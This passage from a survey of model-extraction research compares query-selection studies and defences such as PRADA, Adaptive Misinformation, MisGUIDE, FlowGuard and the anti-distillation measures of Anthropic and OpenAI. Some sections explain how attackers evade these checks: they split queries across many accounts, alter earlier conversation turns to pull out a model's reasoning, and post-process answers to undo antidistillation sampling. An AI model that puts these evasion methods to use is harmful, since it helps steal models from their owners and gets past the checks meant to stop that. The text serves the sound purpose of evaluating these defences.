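The paper concludes that victims built on foundation models are easier to steal, but the right-hand column is an extreme case. The attacker and the victim use the same downloaded network, so the attacker has every layer of the victim except the last and only has to copy a linear classifier whose inputs it already knows. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that this can be easy. The ViT-L/16 victims were also much more accurate than the ResNet ones, by 17 points on CIFAR-10, and accurate victims tend to be easier to match.

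The pattern was much less clear when the owner trained all the layers. On CIFAR-10, agreement was between 90% and 94% for all six victims, regardless of network type. On Caltech-256, a large ResNet was easier to copy than a mid-sized foundation model (61.7% agreement against 57.0%). The risk therefore seems to come largely from using a public network without changing it much.

The evidence that the attacker's network matters is stronger. Against a CIFAR-10 victim built on a small ResNet, changing the clone from another ResNet to CLIP, a foundation model, raised agreement from 64.5% to 77.1%. Against a foundation-model victim for indoor scenes, a better clone raised agreement from 25.4% to 46.8%. Few rules for selecting query images have produced gains that large. However, ResNet clones did as well or better against some of the smaller victims.

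The study repeated its indoor-scene comparison with queries chosen by entropy and by k-centre. Foundation-model victims were still easier to copy under both rules.

In an earlier experiment, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, copied a Caltech-256 classifier with and without pre-training, using 10,000 pictures from the victim's own dataset. A clone pre-trained on ImageNet reached 78.1% accuracy, compared with the victim's 78.4%. A clone with the same architecture but random starting weights reached 20.1%. Both clones used queries from the ideal source, so the choice of queries cannot explain the difference.

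Enough queries can make up for missing pre-training. In one experiment, a clone that had not been pre-trained learned to copy an ImageNet classifier, reaching 18.1% accuracy after 100,000 queries and 77.8% after a million.

### Does high-value data make better queries?

Some training examples contribute more to a model than others. In *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024) asked whether the most valuable examples also make the best queries. They measured an example's value by its Shapley value, the average improvement in accuracy from adding it to training sets of every size and composition.

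Suppose a training set contains only two pictures of the same cat. Accuracy is 10% with neither picture, 60% with either one, and 62% with both. A picture adds 50 points if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 26. Removing one picture from the full set lowers accuracy by only 2 points, so judging it by that drop alone would make it look almost worthless. Calculating Shapley values exactly for a large dataset would require training too many models, so Wen and colleagues used a fast approximation based on each example's nearest neighbours.

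With 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures as queries, choosing the most valuable pictures produced a clone with 53.77% accuracy, while choosing the least valuable produced one with 33.29%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 19.25% and 9.25%. Differences in class balance don't explain the CIFAR-10 gap, because both sets were spread almost evenly over the ten classes.

These differences are large for queries from a single source, so they seem to count against the view that only the source matters. But the experiment compared the best pictures with the worst. Random choice would probably fall in between, so an attacker already choosing at random would gain less than 20 points. The attacker would also need correct labels to calculate the values, and an attacker who has those labels has less reason to query the victim.

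The advantage disappeared when the pictures came from a different distribution. Wen and colleagues ranked celebrity faces and TinyImageNet pictures by their value for their own datasets' tasks, then sent them to the CIFAR-10 victim. High-value and low-value queries worked about equally well. They conclude that an attacker can't prepare one set of high-value images and use it against every victim. They tested only one victim in this way, but the result makes sense, because a face that helps one network recognise smiles may not help another recognise lorries.

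### Guided and random choices on tabular data

A service can also explain a prediction by ranking the features that influenced it most. An attack called Autolycus uses this ranking to choose its next queries. For example, if income mattered most to a loan decision, the attacker changes the income and queries the service again.

Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, tested whether the ranking helps by choosing features at random instead and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. Across six datasets and five kinds of model, ranked features did worse than random ones on average, by 0.16 points with the explanation method SHAP and 0.64 with LIME. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Individual results ranged from 15.4 points worse to 9.8 better, with no rule for predicting which victims would benefit.

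Knowing which values to try did help. LIME divides each numerical feature into ranges and reports their boundaries. Querying just outside those ranges, instead of taking a fixed step from the current value, raised agreement by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41. But the ranges are quartiles of background data, so an attacker can calculate similar ones from a few examples of their own. The service's ranges had no consistent advantage over the attacker's.

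Magara and colleagues then built an attack, also called CUTPURSE, that uses no explanations. It adds more varied queries and a search for decision boundaries between pairs of inputs that the victim classifies differently. These two additions raised agreement by 5.9 points on datasets with numerical features but lowered it by 1.7 points on datasets with only categorical features.

The attacker's starting examples mattered more. When they covered only 11 of 17 crop types or 7 of 10 handwritten digits, agreement fell by an average of 9.3 points. With 6 crop types or 4 digits, it fell by 20.2 points. This fits Shafran and colleagues' view quite well, but Magara and colleagues tested fairly simple models and always gave the attacker some in-distribution examples.

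### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

An experiment can show what a selection rule contributes only if everything else stays the same. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, does not rank extraction methods across papers because so many comparisons change several factors at once. At least five factors need to match between the methods being compared.

The query budget should include every input the victim receives. CUTPURSE, for example, counts queries that its own filter later discards. *SoK* recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries and reporting how many queries each attack needs to reach a fixed level of agreement. Comparing attacks at a single budget can mislead, since CUTPURSE can trail simpler attacks at 100 queries but lead them by the time it reaches 250. If a service runs its model many times to produce one explanation, the paper should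 specify whether the budget counts requests or model runs.

**Starting data.** This includes real examples, class names and whatever trained the attacker's image generator, even if the paper calls the attack "data-free".

Soft labels, which give the victim's probability for each class, can make up for missing queries. Zhang, Fang and Shi used them to copy a clothing classifier without sending any pictures from eight of its ten classes, and the clone still recognised 68.7% of the pictures in those eight classes. When they also removed every query picture to which the victim gave those classes more than 10% probability, the figure fell to 16.9%. A selection rule that finds rare classes would probably look much more useful with hard labels.

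A larger clone may need more data before it outperforms a smaller one. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the smaller of two pre-trained networks was often the best clone at 1,000 queries, but the larger one was best when the queries were 45,000 of the victim's training images.

**Pre-training.** The starting weights have to match as well as the architecture, since changing them alone moved accuracy by 58 points on Caltech-256.

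The training procedure needs the same care. Zhang, Fang and Shi found that Adam, a popular training algorithm, always produced much worse clones than a simpler one. The language-model benchmark by Liu and colleagues can't show which attack chooses better queries, because each attack trains its clone differently. Comparisons also depend on how repeated runs are reported. The original Autolycus results came from the clone that agreed best with the victim on the test data, while Magara and colleagues report the average across runs.

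Even a perfectly controlled test shows only how query choice matters under the conditions tested. Marich beat random query selection by a wide margin with a simple clone but had almost no advantage with a pre-trained one. Both results are valid, so an experiment should ideally repeat the comparison with a weak clone and a strong one.

### Where the studies still disagree

Results conflict on when selection helps. *Attackers Can Do Better* found it most useful at budgets of about 10,000 queries or more, but MeaeQ had its largest lead with 191 queries, and on graphs, clustering beat random choice with only 100 queries. This is probably because the selection rules use different information. ActiveThief's rule depends on the clone's predictions, which are poor at first. MeaeQ's relevance filter and the clustering method don't use the clone, so they can work from the first query. No study has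 compared the two kinds of rule on the same victim over a wide range of budgets.

Studies also disagree about whether inputs near decision boundaries make good queries. Wen and colleagues found that pictures that made poor queries tended to lie closer to the boundaries. In CUTPURSE, searching for boundaries helped by an average of 1.6 points. The two results may reflect different kinds of input. A photograph near a boundary is often odd or ambiguous, so a half-trained clone learns little from it about typical pictures. A boundary search on tabular data produces inputs that close in on the point where the victim's output changes, so each one narrows down the rule that the clone has to learn.

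## Can the victim recognise queries from outside its training distribution?

The victim can often recognise queries made by a generator, but natural photographs and ordinary questions are much harder to detect. The victim's owner, unlike the attacker, knows the training distribution and can check whether a query resembles it. However, honest customers also send unusual inputs, so catching more attacks usually means more false alarms.

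A set of queries can be unusual even if no single query is. In the bank example, each applicant from the attacker's lender would look normal to the bank, but a thousand low-debt applicants in a row would look unusual because half of the bank's own applicants have high debt. Some detectors check each query separately, while others check all of a client's queries together to catch such patterns.

The owner can refuse a suspicious query, restrict the account, or return a false answer. A false answer does the attacker more damage because it ends up in the clone's training data, but it is also worse than a refusal for an honest customer, who may not notice it. Some defences skip detection and alter the answers to everyone.

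### Testing the distances between queries

PRADA (Juuti and colleagues, 2019) only detects attacks. It measures the distances between one client's queries and flags the client if a Shapiro–Wilk test indicates that the distances don't follow a normal distribution (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, *FlowGuard*, 2026).

This works well against Jacobian-based augmentation, which shifts every pixel by the same amount. With a step of 0.1 and a digit image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each new image lies √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8 from the one it came from, as long as no pixel reaches its brightness limit, so many distances cluster at exactly 2.8 and don't fit a bell curve.

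If someone copies a CIFAR-10 classifier with natural surrogate images, such as CIFAR-100 photographs, the distances between those images vary much as an honest client's would. PRADA compares queries only with each other, so it can't detect that the images show different things from the training data. It doesn't use the owner's main advantage, which is knowing that data.

A client can also send too few queries for the victim to test. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged only about 670 exchanges per account.

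### Misleading answers to unusual inputs

Adaptive Misinformation judges each query separately and alters the answer if the query looks out-of-distribution, much as Shafran and colleagues did in their false-answer experiment. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, use the victim's own confidence as the test. They train the victim to be confident on its training data and to give every class an equal probability on a public set of unrelated images. They also train a second network, M, to give wrong answers. The customer receives

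y′ = (1 − α) V(x) + α M(x), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(m − τ))),

where V(x) is the victim's list of probabilities, m is the highest of them, τ is the threshold, and ν is 1,000.

The large value of ν makes this almost a switch. With a threshold of 0.9, a query on which the victim is 95% confident gets the genuine answer, and one at 85% gets the false answer. Only queries very close to the threshold get a noticeable mixture, such as 27% misinformation at a confidence of 0.901. (The paper says that lowering τ catches more attack queries, but by this formula raising it does.)

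Kariyappa and Qureshi report that the defence lowers the clone's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. In their most striking result, a Knockoff Nets attack on a classifier for 17 kinds of flower, the defence cut the clone's accuracy to 14.3%, but the victim's own accuracy fell by more than 0.5%, from 98.2% to about 91%. An earlier defence called Prediction Poisoning, which alters every answer, left the clone at 63.6% accuracy when it lowered the victim's accuracy by a similar amount.

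The loss of accuracy can also understate how many honest queries receive false answers. If the defence gives deliberately false answers to the 2% of honest queries it flags, and the victim would have got half of those right, accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

A confidence test can also fail because the victim may be confident about unfamiliar inputs. The retina victim in Knockoff Nets was highly confident about almost any photograph, so the test would have let most of the attacker's queries through unless the extra training had lowered the victim's confidence.

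### Detecting generated images

Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, use a separate network for detection. It turns each image into a list of numbers z, and for each class c the owner calculates the average list μ_c and a table Σ_c of how the numbers vary together. The score for a new query is

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

which is its squared distance from the nearest class, adjusted for how widely that class varies. With a single number, a query 3 units from the average scores 9 if the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if it is 3.

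If the score exceeds a threshold, MisGUIDE returns a random answer with probability p and the genuine answer otherwise. Gurve and colleagues chose p = 0.7, so some honest users still get the right answer after a false alarm. The table shows the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the victim's accuracy for honest users in the last row.

| Attack | Labels | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
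|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Soft | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| DisGUIDE | Soft | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| DisGUIDE | Hard | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| (Victim's accuracy) | | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

Both defences made the clones nearly useless. Adaptive Misinformation did so slightly more thoroughly but lowered accuracy for honest users by 18 points, compared with about 4 for MisGUIDE. The table includes only one setting for each defence, so a different threshold for Adaptive Misinformation might have narrowed the gap. The third row suggests that defences of this kind can protect victims that return hard labels, although Schwarzer and colleagues say they can't.

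Gurve and colleagues measure the detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random outside image gets a more suspicious score than a random inside one. The AUROC was 98.0% for CIFAR-100 images against CIFAR-10 images, barely more than the 97.7% they got from the same network's confidence alone. The loss of accuracy gives a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, which AUROC doesn't measure. Each false alarm on CIFAR-10 should remove about 0.7 × (0.955 − 0.1) = 0.6 correct answers on average, so a loss of 3.7 points suggests that MisGUIDE flagged around 6% of CIFAR-10 images.

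After fine-tuning, the detector was also a more accurate CIFAR-10 classifier than the victim it protects (about 98% versus 95.5%). An owner with such a network might prefer to sell access to it instead of the victim, and would then need another way to protect it.

FlowGuard estimates how likely each query is under the training distribution. Schwarzer and colleagues train a flow, a network that gradually turns random noise into images and can also run backwards. For a query x, they run it backwards to get the noise z and calculate

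log p(x) = log p₀(z) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂f/∂z) dt,

where p₀ is the bell-curve density of the noise and f is the velocity at which the flow moves each point. The integral corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space along the way. FlowGuard blocks the query if the result is below a threshold.

For each attack, the test used 200 attack queries and 200 honest ones. First one client sent all the attack queries, and then 100 clients split them.

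| Detector | MAZE queries caught | DisGUIDE queries caught | Honest queries flagged | Caught with 100 clients (MAZE / DisGUIDE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 84.0% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% / 0% |
| FDINet | 54.5% | 100% | 53% | 50.0% / 100% |
| FlowGuard | 96.5% | 100% | 17% | 96.5% / 100% |

FDINet, an earlier detector, examines the victim's internal activations. PRADA's collapse is unsurprising, because dividing 200 queries among 100 clients leaves two per client. Two queries give only one distance, which is too little to test the shape of a distribution. A real campaign would give PRADA more data. FlowGuard is unaffected because it ignores who sent a query.

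Schwarzer and colleagues designed FlowGuard for systems that detect intrusions into energy networks, but they tested it only on CIFAR-10 and only against generated queries, with one run per condition. Natural surrogate data could be harder to catch, since networks that estimate likelihood sometimes rate outside images as more likely than their own training images. Schwarzer and colleagues mention house numbers and CIFAR-10 as a known example.

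### How many honest queries get flagged

Suppose a service receives a million honest queries and a thousand from an attacker. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 10,000 of the honest queries. If it also caught 965 of the attacker's queries, matching FlowGuard's detection rate for MAZE, only 9% of the flagged queries would come from the attacker. At FlowGuard's actual false-alarm rate of 17%, it would flag 170,000 honest queries, and fewer than one in 170 flagged queries would come from the attacker.

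Counting flags per client helps the victim spot an attacker. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest client who sends 200 queries would trigger about two false alarms on average, so a client with 150 flags would stand out. But an attacker with many accounts spreads the queries across them, so each account gets fewer flags. False alarms from the same honest client also aren't independent. A customer whose camera has a dirty lens might trigger the detector with every photograph.

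### Which attacker the defence has to stop

Comparing queries with the training data is less useful for a general-purpose language model, because people ask it about almost anything. Several defences instead alter every answer to make it less useful for training a clone. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can say whether such a defence works without specifying the attacker's query budget (Q), data budget (D) and interface profile. The data budget is the number of different prompts the attacker has, and the interface profile describes what the service lets the attacker control, how it processes the answers, and what it returns.

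Papers usually set Q equal to D, so the attacker sends every prompt once. With a larger Q, the attacker can ask again when an answer is poor. Methods for choosing queries would matter most when Q is smaller than D, because the attacker can't send every prompt, but Libon and colleagues didn't test this case.

The case study was antidistillation sampling, which shifts the victim's word choices towards those it estimates will harm a clone. In the original evaluation, this lowered the clone's accuracy on school mathematics by about 40%, while lowering the victim's by 20%. The attacker in that evaluation sent each of 5,231 questions once and trained on the answers as received.

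Libon and colleagues repeated the test at five strengths of the defence, all of which left the victim at least 70% accurate. Simple local processing of the answers, which needs no extra queries, recovered much of the clone's lost accuracy. With a query budget at least twice the data budget, the clone recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. Allowing one more form of input, which some services offer and others have removed, added about 5 points. With this input and larger query budgets, the clone recovered almost completely at every setting.

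Libon and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to allow the attacker twice as many queries, because the defence makes honest users ask again too. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, an honest user needs an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, attempts per correct answer. For 5,231 questions, that is about 7,500 queries, and it would be strange to assume that the attacker gives up sooner. A stronger defence produces more wrong answers, so it justifies a larger query budget.

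This is only one defence, and Libon and colleagues didn't look for the strongest attack on it. But their results show that the same defence can look strong or nearly useless depending on which attacker it is tested against.

### The same defences against different attacks

Liu and colleagues compared six attacks on language models and tested ten defences in their benchmark. In the defence tests, the victim was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the clones started from a 7-billion-parameter one. Three of the defences inspect queries in batches of 50, and Liu and colleagues tested these three against two of the attacks, SeqKD and QEDKS.

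| Detector | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

MMD and SEAT flagged every batch of QEDKS's questions, which come from templates and follow-ups, but almost no batches of SeqKD's questions, which come mostly from real chatbot users. Choosing questions more deliberately can therefore make a method easier to detect, and QEDKS's higher accuracy with the Qwen models comes with this greater risk of detection.

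The false-alarm figures mean very little because Liu and colleagues measured them on only four honest batches. PRADA's 25% is one flagged batch. Even a detector that flags half of all honest batches would flag none of the four one time in 16.

Three other defences altered the answers to make them worse training data. Their effects on the clone's accuracy were small and depended on the attack:

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
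|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Trace Rewriting, which rewrites the complete answer, was the only defence that lowered accuracy in all three attacks, and each drop was less than one point. These results may understate how well the defences work. If the clone learned little from the victim's answers, as seemed likely in the Llama tests, a defence could not lower the clone's accuracy much.

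The remaining four defences are meant to prove afterwards that someone copied the model. Three hide a statistical signal in the victim's answers and look for it in the clone, but the signal didn't consistently survive the clone's training. The fourth, DuFFin, compares a suspect model's answers with the victim's on a set of test questions. It gave the extracted clone the higher score in only 2 of 12 comparisons with models that hadn't been copied from the victim, which is worse than guessing.

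### What Anthropic measured

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that early evidence pointed to a reduction of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that Claude writes while working towards an answer.

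The defences focus on this reasoning because it makes especially good training data. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a clone Anthropic trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

The defences have three layers:

1. New accounts can no longer change the earlier parts of a conversation around Claude's reasoning, which distillers had done to extract it.
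2. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, or fewer than 1,000 per million honest requests.
3. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay for blocked requests.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack. These measures target attempts to extract the reasoning, so they don't depend on whether a prompt is out-of-distribution.

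The 90 to 99% figure refers to the amount of data taken, and the quality of the resulting clones could fall by much less. Liu and colleagues' clones hardly improved between 100 and 10,000 queries, although they were much smaller models and the victim was not a frontier system. The figure could also miss undetected campaigns, because it depends on recognising which customers are distillers. Distillers can still collect Claude's final answers.

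These measures also burden honest customers. Anthropic acknowledges that changing the earlier conversation has legitimate uses, and some developers have had to update their software. Customers also pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying for trillions of tokens.

OpenAI described similar protections in November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When a model carries out a long task by itself, its reasoning often shows the first sign of a problem,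 and a customer who can't read it may not notice the problem until it has caused damage.
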